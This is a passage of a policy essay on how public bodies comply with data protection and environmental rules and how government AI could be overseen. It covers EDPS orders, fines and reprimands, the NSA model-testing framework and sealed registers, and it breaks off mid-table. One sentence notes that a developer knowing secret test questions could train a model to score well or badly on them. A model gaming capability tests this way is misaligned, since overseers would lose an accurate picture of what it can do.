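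The EDPS does not deserve credit for every change. Microsoft had announced in 2021 that it would keep more of its European customers' data in Europe, and would probably have done so without the order. The contract changes are better evidence that the order worked, because they address the EDPS's findings point by point. The Commission had received the EDPS's recommendations before the investigation began, but the EDPS still found serious infringements in 2024. The Commission fixed them in the 16 months after the order.

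The EDPS also investigated data transfers under the institutions' cloud contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. In February 2025 it closed those investigations without finding that the transfers were lawful, citing the pending Microsoft 365 litigation, limited resources and other priorities. It said that institutions had become more aware of their duties and that it might reopen the investigations.

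### The order that Europol delete data

Europol, the EU's police agency, receives large collections of data from national forces, often copied from seized phones and computers. The law let it keep data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. A suspect's phone also contains messages from people who have nothing to do with a crime, such as a dentist or a child's teacher. Until Europol has sorted the data, it can't tell whose data it may keep.

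In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort each new collection of data within six months or delete it, and gave it a year to do the same with the data it already held. Europol didn't have to keep to that timetable for long, because the Parliament and Council amended the Europol Regulation with effect from 28 June 2022. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, an article on a Swedish digital rights site, explains that transitional rules let Europol go on processing data it had already collected, under certain conditions.

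The EDPS argued that this undermined its independence and made its order ineffective. On 16 September 2022 it asked the General Court to annul two of the new provisions, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. The court dismissed the case a year later because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS, as Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible* reported. The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the EDPS had the right to sue.

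The Court of Justice disagreed on 17 November 2026. It held that the EDPS, unlike the main EU institutions, must show that a law directly affects its own legal position, and that it had not shown this. According to Baldari's *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (2026), the judges noted that the EDPS is not a constitutional body and so has a limited mandate. They did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected people's rights.

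The EDPS keeps all its powers over the institutions and used them successfully against the Commission, so Alexandersson goes too far in thinking the ruling makes it meaningless. There is also a good argument for the Court's position. Elected legislators are entitled to decide what data the police may keep, and they did so in a public law, which is much better than Europol quietly ignoring the order.

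However, the legislators also applied the new rules to data that Europol had already kept for too long. A company ordered to delete data can lobby to change the law, but it would rarely succeed within six months. Few others could challenge the amendment. The Parliament, the Council, the Commission and national governments can sue without showing that a law affects them, but the Parliament and the Council had just passed this one. A person whose messages are on someone else's seized phone probably doesn't know that Europol has them.

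### Allegations about Europol's data tools

In 2026 the technology publication *Computer Weekly* and the investigative outlets Correctiv and Solomon made new allegations about Europol, citing internal documents and former senior officials. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) summarises them. One concerns the Computer Forensics Network, a system that reportedly held phone records, financial transactions, locations and identity documents, including those of people never suspected of a crime. Its logs of administrators' activity were reportedly so poor that Europol might not have been able to tell who had opened or changed a record.

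The other allegation concerns an internal intelligence tool known as the Pressure Cooker, which Europol reportedly used without adequate safeguards or oversight.

Europol rejects the allegations and says they misrepresent its operations and legal framework. It says it approached the EDPS on its own initiative about its IT systems' compliance and is adding safeguards as it moves to a new forensic system. In July 2026 Front-Lex, a migration campaign group, asked the EDPS to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). By early November the EDPS had started a fact-finding inquiry but had not found a violation. The allegations are serious, but for now they are weaker evidence than the 2022 order, which followed a formal investigation.

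In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would expand Europol's cooperation with private companies and its access to national data. *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (Bellaert, 2026) argues that the proposal does not fix existing gaps in accountability. *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), by the campaign group Statewatch, describes the proposal as part of a wider plan to use more AI in policing.

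### Frontex and its interviews at the border

Frontex, the EU's border agency, interviews people whom border guards have intercepted. It may pass data about suspected cross-border criminals to Europol only when Europol strictly needs it. In January 2025 the EDPS reprimanded Frontex for breaking the rules on these transfers, according to its list of press releases, *Pressemitteilungen*. A reprimand is a formal finding of a breach and carries no fine.

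The EDPS had been looking at the interviews since an audit in October 2022, which led to 32 recommendations. One of its main concerns was fairness, since someone who has just been caught at a border may not feel free to refuse an interview. Frontex carried out some of the recommendations late and others only in part, and in 2024 the EDPS opened a formal investigation.

By May 2025 five recommendations were still pending, and the EDPS was handling ten more through the investigation. It closed the audit that November, after Frontex had adopted rules for collecting such data and sending it to Europol, and left Frontex to finish some security measures. The investigation into the interviews continued. The EDPS sent Frontex a preliminary assessment of the suspected breaches, but more than three years after the audit began, it had not made a final decision on whether the interviews were lawful.

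### Checking AI before Europol uses it

Europol must consult the EDPS before it starts certain risky kinds of data processing. In 2025 the EDPS issued eight opinions in response, several of them about machine learning. For example, Europol wanted to develop new models for analysing large datasets and to use existing models to sort personal data it had not yet categorised. The EDPS examined whether this was lawful, necessary and proportionate.

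One Europol tool was meant to find faces in images and videos and automatically blur those of children. It was unclear which rules applied to adapting the model with images from public sources, so Europol paused the consultation and planned to return with a new impact assessment. Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, Europol had to satisfy an outside supervisor, and it stopped to resolve a legal doubt before going ahead. The pause also had a downside, because the tool could have protected children's privacy.

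The EDPS also examined whether the Commission relied solely on automated decisions to choose trainees for its Blue Book programme. It closed that preliminary inquiry in July 2025 but then decided to audit the traineeship office.

### The EDPS as AI supervisor

As market surveillance authority for the institutions' AI, the EDPS can demand documents, inspect premises without notice, and restrict or withdraw a system. It is also a notified body, so it can assess certain biometric and emotion recognition systems before an institution puts them into service.

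These roles could conflict. Suppose the EDPS approves an agency's face-matching system, and a year later someone complains about false matches. The EDPS would then have to investigate a system it had approved. It plans to separate the two functions, but both would remain within the same organisation.

To prepare, the EDPS set up an AI unit in October 2024 and asked institutions to list their systems. Participation was voluntary, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*, so the list may be incomplete. The list includes more than 100 systems in use or development. High-risk uses were most common in policing, borders and justice, and in recruitment. Some systems span more than one jurisdiction, for example when national authorities supply the data and an EU agency runs the software. The EDPS expects to need legal clarification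 on how to supervise these.

In March 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, its plan for the next two years. It still had to set up procedures for complaints, fines, audits and incident reports, although the high-risk rules were then due to apply that August. The postponement to December 2027 gives it more time, but also leaves the institutions' high-risk systems without those rules for longer.

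The EDPS intends to work cooperatively. It runs a network of AI contacts in the institutions and a pilot scheme in which they can test systems under its guidance. It says this is partly because it supervises bodies that serve the public interest, not "profit driven market operators". That resembles the argument for lighter duties, applied to enforcement instead of the law. Advice can prevent mistakes, and an institution is more likely to ask for help if it doesn't expect punishment. But the Commission was serving the public interest when it signed its Microsoft contract, and the EDPS's advice had not been enough.

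Resources may limit the EDPS more than its legal powers do. The plan refers to hundreds of AI systems across about 80 institutions and calls adequate staff and money a prerequisite for supervising them. In 2025 the EDPS carried out six audits or visits. At that rate, visiting every institution once would take about 13 years. It received 133 complaints within its remit, 23% more than in 2024, and ended the year with 180 open. Another 2,725 complaints fell outside its remit, up from 555, and it answered all of them. The EDPS linked the increase to AI tools that send people to the wrong authority.

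### Broken rules and a successful order

One reading of this record is that even institutions that help write the rules don't reliably follow them. The Commission broke the data protection regulation that it had itself proposed. According to the EDPS, it also failed to carry out a legally required consultation with supervisors about its public information on the EU's new border entry system. The Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency each dismissed their data protection officer, who checks compliance from the inside, without first getting the EDPS's consent. Those dismissals count especially against the claim that public bodies can police themselves, because the consent rule exists to protect these officers.

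However, the Commission officials who buy software are different from those who draft privacy law, and the Commission disputed the EDPS's interpretation in court. Europol and Frontex broke laws that other institutions had adopted. The EDPS also tends to investigate where it already suspects a problem, so we can't tell from its cases how often institutions comply.

On a more hopeful reading, the Commission complied in the Microsoft 365 case because an outside supervisor had the power to give it orders. The threat of a fine can hardly explain the result, since the EDPS could have imposed at most €500,000 a year. The order to stop data transfers was probably a bigger threat, because it could have disrupted software that the Commission's staff used every day. But this is one case, and it took more than four years from the start of the investigation. In the Europol case, the EDPS did not prevail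 once legislators took the agency's side.

The EDPS is not fully independent either, because the Parliament and the Council, which it supervises, choose its head. Wiewiórowski's five-year term ended in December 2024. The selection process was still under way in 2025, and in December 2026 the EDPS still listed him as supervisor. Someone in that position might be tempted to avoid conflict with the two institutions, although he pursued his case against both over Europol until he lost.

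## Do public bodies comply less than firms, and do penalties move them?

Audits of US agencies and EU institutions measure them against their own rules. They can't show whether firms would have done better, because few firms have public audits. The yearly evaluation of a US agency's security is usually public, but a bank's security tests normally stay with the bank and its regulator. Outsiders tend to learn about a company's weak security only after a breach. Agencies have a long list of known failures partly because auditors examine them closely.

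A fair comparison of compliance requires public bodies and firms that do the same work under the same law and regulator. American environmental law allows such a comparison.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public and private facilities complied with the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. Their air pollution data covered about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Konisky and Teodoro chose these two industries because a public hospital pollutes the air in much the same way as a private one. Their water data, from 2010 to 2013, covered 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of those utilities.

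They then estimated the effect of ownership while holding other things constant, including past violations, the state, the year, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Being a "high-priority" air violator | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
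| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29% more |
| Receiving a fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |

The differences are smaller in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke air rules in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. Among water utilities, it added about one health violation a year for every 50 utilities.

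The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker than the evidence on violations. Only the gap in fines was statistically significant. Public water utilities were also 3% less likely to face formal action after a violation, but if ownership made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. Konisky and Teodoro still treat this result as support for their argument because they had data on nearly every utility of that size. When they added every other kind of large air polluter to the analysis, the difference in compliance was no longer significant, perhaps because the facilities had too little in common.

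One explanation for the gap is that public bodies find it harder to comply and face weaker consequences when caught. A city waterworks that needs a new filter has to persuade politicians to raise water charges, whereas a private utility can pass on the cost more easily. A firm that breaks the rules may lose customers and investors, but a public body rarely does, and a regulator can't credibly threaten to close a body such as the US Navy.

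Public bodies also have political allies who can change the law for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a court case over a dam that violated environmental law, then got an exemption from Congress. Europol escaped most of an order to delete data when legislators changed the law. If regulators expect legislators to overrule them, they have less reason to act.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Public hospitals may also have older buildings or poorer patients than private ones nearby, and data on the surrounding county would only partly account for these differences.

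### Studies that disagree

Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, also found more health violations at public water systems than at private ones, but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. The second finding contradicts the largest difference in the earlier study. This disagreement matters because a missed test is usually the staff's fault, while a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

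Labcompare's *Study Identifies U.S. Hotspots for Drinking Water Quality Violations* reports that a University of Oregon study mapped U.S. drinking water violations and found that clusters of them were associated with private ownership. The study compared places rather than similar utilities, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of ownership itself.

Evidence from a third law, the Clean Water Act, is mixed. The Act limits what facilities may discharge into rivers, and Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied about 2,500 of them in six states. Municipal sewage works broke the limits more often than private facilities did, but other government sites, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke them less often. The sewage works were better at reporting, according to *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a University of Kansas summary of the research.

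In these studies, whether public bodies comply less than firms depends on the service and the duty. The studies don't show that public bodies are generally worse, but they also don't support the idea that public bodies need less supervision.

Applying these findings to AI takes some guesswork. A waterworks can measure a pollutant against a numerical limit, but AI rules often let an agency decide what counts as adequate testing. Very few of the facilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied were federal (15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities), so their results are weak evidence about departments like Homeland Security. And no private company runs a border, so the most coercive government uses of AI have no commercial equivalent to compare them with.

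The budget problem probably applies to AI too. A benefits office that wants to test a fraud model on a thousand old cases needs staff to do it, and must pay them from a budget that politicians set.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

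The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because companies that make neither automatically got full marks.

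A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, and a need for secrecy doesn't explain those scores, because a reward scheme needs publicity to attract reports.

Wang and colleagues sometimes scored generously. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Some commitments were also so vague that it is hard to say what would count as keeping them.

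The 53% can't be compared with the audit results for agencies, because the two measure different things. US agencies left many questions about their AI safeguards blank. In both cases, though, outsiders can't tell whether the work wasn't done or just wasn't documented.

### Being public or policing oneself

The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Federal agencies are in a similar position with OMB's AI rules.

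The environmental studies help separate the effect of public ownership from that of self-policing, because the public and private facilities in them answer to the same outside regulator. The differences in compliance between the two groups are mostly modest. Comparisons of similar bodies with and without an outside check are harder to find. The nearest cases are agencies that corrected faults after auditors reported them, and the European Commission, which fixed its Microsoft 365 contract after an order. Ownership stayed the same in those cases, and outside pressure seems to have prompted the fixes. This suggests that self-policing weakens compliance more than public ownership does, although auditors don't choose their targets at random and some of the faults might have gone away anyway.

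Self-monitoring can work if somebody checks it. Many US pollution laws require facilities to monitor themselves, and the government checks them through inspections and reviews of their reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*. A water utility tests its own water but has to report the results.

Showing that agencies do about as well as firms is not enough to establish that agencies keep their own safeguards. Few legislators would exempt firms from a safety law because they had kept half of their voluntary promises.

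### Where the money from a fine goes

The remaining premise is that penalties designed for firms don't work on public bodies. Suppose the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fines the Home Office £1 million. The Home Office pays with money from the Treasury, and the fine goes back to the Treasury, so the government as a whole is no poorer.

A fine on a city council, by contrast, takes money out of its budget, and the council may then have to cut a service that the victims of the breach use. The ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) objects that fines punish victims twice "in the form of reduced budgets for vital public services".

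These two objections conflict. If a fine only moves money from one part of government to another, the public loses little, but the fine may not worry anyone. If it shrinks a body's budget, managers have a reason to avoid it. A firm's managers don't usually pay its fines either. Its shareholders do, but they can sell their shares or replace the managers, while a council's residents have to wait for an election.

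### Reprimands in Britain

In June 2022 the ICO began a two-year trial in which it mostly reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them. The commissioner, John Edwards, wrote that he was "not convinced large fines on their own are as effective a deterrent" in the public sector, according to Civil Service World's *Information Commissioner’s Office reviews public sector approach*.

During the trial the ICO issued about 77 reprimands, 80% of them to public bodies. It also imposed four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million. The ICO estimated that the fines could have reached £23.2 million under the old approach.

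ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) found that nearly half of the data protection officers in central government reported new or better procedures because of the trial. Published reprimands embarrassed organisations and got the attention of senior managers. But in councils and other local bodies, many people had never heard of the reprimands. Several data protection officers there said the weaker threat of fines made it harder to argue for staff and money. Some public bodies believed the ICO had stopped regulating them.

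The difference may be due more to the ICO's regular meetings with senior officials in central government, which most local bodies didn't get, than to reprimands. So the trial can't show how well reprimands work alone.

The trial is weak evidence in other ways too. The ICO reviewed its own policy, though with staff who had not designed it, and relied heavily on the opinions of the officials it regulates. It couldn't link trends in complaints or data breaches to the trial. The ICO also made little use of enforcement notices, which order an organisation to change what it does, so the trial mainly compared fines with public criticism and provides little evidence about binding orders.

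The ICO decided in November 2025 to keep the approach, as Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach* reported. It now fines public bodies only in "the most egregious cases", according to the ICO's *Public sector approach*. Regulators in over a third of European Economic Area countries don't fine public bodies at all, those in another third impose reduced fines, and the rest treat public bodies like anyone else.

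### Fines in the Netherlands

In 2021 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal. The regulator's policy normally limited fines to €1 million per breach, but it considered this breach too serious for that limit, according to Out-Law's *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

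In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list held 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The tax authority had no legal basis for the list, and much of the information was wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

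The regulator has supervised the tax authority more closely since 2024, according to a government letter to parliament (1848.nl, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst*, 2026). Progress has been slow. In September 2025 the regulator found that the tax authority still lacked a complete register of how it used personal data, a basic legal requirement, although staff were working hard on one (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). In March 2026 it found that the tax authority's privacy organisation had visibly improved but that a considerable number of problems remained (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

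In November 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) reported that the tax authority failed on ten of the twelve points checked, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) describes some of the failures: the tax authority didn't log well enough who looked at which data, couldn't show that people played a meaningful part in decisions that involved algorithms, and did too little to prevent discrimination when software selected cases. A spokesperson said that fixing everything would take several more years.

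Two record fines did not make the tax authority comply within four years. They may still have helped, since nobody knows how it would have behaved without them. Both fines punished past conduct, and the authority had already switched off the blacklist in 2020. Neither provided money for new computer systems or staff, and the regulator is now calling for more investment.

The tax authority responded more quickly to a simpler demand. The regulator concluded that the authority was breaking the law by putting people's citizen numbers in payment references, and wrote to ask it to stop. *Fiscus stopt met BSN in betalingen, zegt AP* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that the authority agreed to switch to random numbers by the end of 2026. This request needed only one specific change, while the wider failures involve many old systems.

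### Fining federal sites in the United States

In April 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such penalties. That October Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites, including military bases, for breaking hazardous waste law. The act also let the EPA issue orders to other federal agencies under that law.

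The act largely avoids the circularity problem, because a state's fine moves money out of the federal budget and the state must generally spend it on protecting the environment. But Congress gave the Energy Department three years' grace for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, because the department had few ways to treat it.

The EPA says federal sites now have to follow environmental law to the same extent as any other facility. The agency can fine them under the hazardous waste, clean air and drinking water laws. Where it cannot fine a site or give it orders, it negotiates an agreement with the site, according to its *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*.

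Military bases have operated under the 1992 act for more than thirty years, so outside penalties evidently don't stop them from functioning. It is harder to tell whether the fines reduced pollution, because Congress was also spending heavily to clean up many of the same sites.

The most direct evidence on penalties comes from Earnhart and Jacobson's study of water pollution. After a regulator took enforcement action against a government facility, that facility committed fewer violations. Private facilities showed no significant change. Public managers may respond to pressures other than money, according to the University of Kansas summary. The study combined several kinds of enforcement, so it doesn't show that fines in particular work. But it is strong evidence against the broader claim that penalties don't change how public bodies behave.

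### Alternatives to fines

An order to stop using a system can be a bigger threat to an agency than a fine, because the agency loses whatever benefit it gets from the system. This was probably true for the Commission in the Microsoft 365 case. But stopping can also hurt the public, for example if the software pays pensions. In such cases, a regulator could instead order the agency to have staff review every refusal while it repairs the system.

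Legislators can also attach conditions to a budget. Cutting an agency's general funds would work much like a fine, and could leave it with less money to fix the fault. It makes more sense to set money aside for testing, or to hold back money that officials want but the public will hardly miss. In its defence policy act for 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's office's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions another option, help with compliance, alongside stronger incentives.

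Personal penalties fall on the people who make the decisions. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground of hazardous waste crimes, and an appeals court rejected their claim to federal immunity. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 protects federal employees from civil fines for their official work but leaves them open to criminal penalties. With AI, it is often unclear whom to blame, because a vendor, a data team and several managers may all have contributed to a high error rate. Personal penalties would work better for a narrower offence, such as certifying a test that never took place. If they covered more than that, officials might stop writing problems down.

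Lawsuits can compensate people harmed by a system, which fines and orders normally don't. After the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency and a contractor agreed to a $63 million settlement over records on about 22 million people. After its 2017 breach, Equifax agreed to provide up to $425 million for about 147 million people. Both settlements come to about $3 per person affected, although OPM victims had to show a financial loss to get anything. More importantly, Equifax also paid $275 million in penalties to states and a federal regulator, while OPM paid none.

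Courts can also force an agency to search for information when it would rather not. In September 2026 the highest Dutch administrative court ruled for two people who wanted to know whether they were on the tax authority's blacklists. The finance minister must decide their request again because officials had not searched a sealed data store, according to the Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026). But only people who already suspect they are on a list will bring such a case.

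## How state AI could be overseen

A company that sells a high-risk face-matching product in the EU will have to register it, show that it meets technical requirements and report serious incidents to a regulator. Outsiders can learn from the register that the system exists. The technical check gives them some idea of how well it should work, and the incident reports show when it has gone wrong. If an intelligence service builds its own version, the AI Act's national security exclusion removes all three duties, and the regulator may not know that the system exists.

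The loss of incident reports can also affect people outside government. Suppose the service buys a commercial product and finds that it often mistakes one brother for another. A hospital using the same product would want to know, but the Act does not require the service to report it.

An exemption that depends on who runs a system also gives people a reason to transfer the system to an exempt operator. For example, an Illinois shopping mall that wanted to avoid asking for consent could ask the police to run its face-scanning cameras and pass on the alerts. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. There is better evidence of government turning to private companies, since US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant. A duty that applies to the use of a system is harder to escape than one that applies only to certain operators.

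### When the tester is also the customer

The US framework for testing the most capable AI models began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US military networks, decides which models are "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

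The White House finished the framework around the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some details leaked, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know exactly which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

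Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that doesn't explain why the rules on early access are secret too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the president meant only the testing method to be classified. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

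The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys models and has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic.

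Suppose NSA testers discover that a new model can break into a common brand of router. To protect the public, they should tell the manufacturer and ask the developer to restrict the model. But the agency's spies may want to use the flaw abroad, which they can't do once the manufacturer fixes it. Pentagon officials negotiating a contract might also find a slow review useful as leverage. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, but outsiders probably couldn't tell if it had. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar point about harmful capabilities that companies build and governments use, saying "we wouldn't know" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*).

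The NSA still has to be involved, because few organisations know as much about hacking. The order also calls for limits on how the government uses and discloses what developers share. But the framework covers companies' models before release, not how agencies use them afterwards. A separate presidential memorandum directs national security bodies to ensure their AI is reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is another requirement that the executive branch has set for itself, and the same memorandum directs those bodies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

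The United States has faced a similar conflict of interest before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up and had a new commission regulate commercial reactors. Congress could similarly give the final decision on AI tests to a body that neither spies nor buys weapons, with NSA staff as advisers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before the order. To take on this role, it would need more staff with security clearances, and the NSA might be reluctant to share its best techniques.

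### An overseer with clearance

A government could protect secrets without weakening safety obligations by keeping the commercial standard and changing who checks compliance. The agency would run the same tests as a company, and an outside overseer with security clearance would review the results.

Britain has an overseer of this kind for surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, to authorise the interception of someone's calls. In an urgent case the interception can start first, but it must stop if the commissioner refuses approval. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads these judges, has inspectors who visit the agencies and check their records. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual report is public except for its sensitive parts.

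The commissioner still depends partly on agencies' honesty. MI5, the domestic security service, stored some intercepted data without proper safeguards for years and told the commissioner only in 2019. A tribunal later ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. For AI, the inspectors would need to run their own tests as well as read the agency's test results.

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a weaker role. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its experts have clearance and can inspect the sites, but can only recommend changes. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, so ignoring one is awkward. Even an advisory body needs its access protected by law. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and staff, and Congress responded the next year by writing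 "prompt and unfettered access" into law.

Security clearances take time and money, and an overseer who spends years working in secret with an agency may adopt its views. An overseer's independence can also be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it with one member and unable to do most of its work. A president would find it harder to disable an overseer who reports to the legislature.

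### Sealed registers and published counts

A sealed register lists secret systems for officials cleared to read it. The EU's non-public database for police and border AI is a precedent, though its entries leave out too much. A better version would require full entries, including test results and known weaknesses, and would publish the number of entries for each agency and type of use.

American courts have long done something similar with wiretaps, publishing an annual report that counts the orders judges have approved and gives the types of crime, costs and arrests. Legislators can use the report to see whether wiretaps are becoming more common, without suspects learning that the police are tapping their phones.

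The main danger of a sealed register is theft, because a single database of secret AI systems and their faults would be valuable to a foreign spy. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about the model details the government will collect under the June order. The 2015 theft of security clearance files makes this a serious objection. Agencies could keep the technical details on their own secure systems and store only an index at the overseer's office, although inspections would then take longer.

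### Waivers that expire

Some government AI systems will need exceptions to safety rules. A legislature can make these exceptions safer by requiring written reasons, an end date and notice to its members. The US Department of Homeland Security must give written reasons when it waives its own AI bans, but it doesn't have to set an end date or notify Congress.

Under American hazardous waste law, the president can exempt a federal site if that is in the "paramount interest of the United States", but only for a year at a time, and must report each exemption to Congress with the reason. In 1995 President Clinton used this power for the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, after workers sued over the burning of toxic waste. The base could withhold classified information but still had to follow the rules on handling waste. An AI waiver could similarly allow an agency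 to keep a test report secret while still requiring it to run the test.

However, Clinton and his successors renewed the exemption every year. France's yearly orders on communications data similarly became routine. Limiting the number of renewals allowed without a vote would help, although it would take legislators' time and might force a debate on something they would rather keep secret.

### Access that auditors can enforce

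Several US agencies gave auditors little or nothing when asked about DOGE, so a right to records needs a consequence for refusal. Congress strengthened inspectors general's access to records in 2016, after the FBI and other agencies withheld files from them. For AI, Congress could go further and forbid an agency to keep using a high-impact system if it misses a deadline for handing over the test results and logs. This would give the agency a reason to answer quickly, whereas a lawsuit over access can take longer than the audit.

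Auditors also need records to examine. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that AI used for "personal convenience", such as a query whose results nobody uses, need not leave a federal record. Agencies must keep AI material that they rely on for decisions, but each agency mainly decides what qualifies, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). This is sensible for a private note that a chatbot tidied up, but much less so for a face search, because an officer who runs one out of curiosity may never use the result officially and so may not have to record it. A specific duty to log every face search would remove that doubt.

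Giving auditors access takes staff time and raises the risk of leaks. Agencies could reduce both by having auditors work on agency computers instead of sending them copies.

### Power to suspend

The US government can stop a company's model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the department had never before used this power to control access to a model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

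Outsiders have much less power over the government's own systems, but an American court has restricted the use of one before. The NSA once collected records of most Americans' phone calls under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Analysts could search the records only with numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. In January 2009 the government told the court that an automated alert list had been checking thousands of numbers that didn't meet this standard. That March, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except when someone's life was in imminent danger. The NSA fixed its procedures and regained its usual access later that year.

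An overseer can restrict a secret counter-terrorism system without switching it off. But the court had relied on the government's own reports, and the violations had gone on for more than two years before it learned of them.

### A border agency's face-matching tool

Suppose a border agency plans to use a tool to compare 100,000 arriving travellers a day with a watchlist of wanted people. In trials, the tool wrongly flagged one traveller in 10,000, which would mean about ten false alerts a day. If two people on the list arrive that day and the tool catches both, ten of its 12 alerts are wrong. Officers therefore need to know that most alerts are mistakes, even though the tool is wrong about very few travellers.

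Under the designs above, the agency would test the tool before launch on photographs taken at its own desks. A cleared overseer would repeat some of the tests and read the impact assessment. The agency would then divide the information as follows.

| Subject | Published | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
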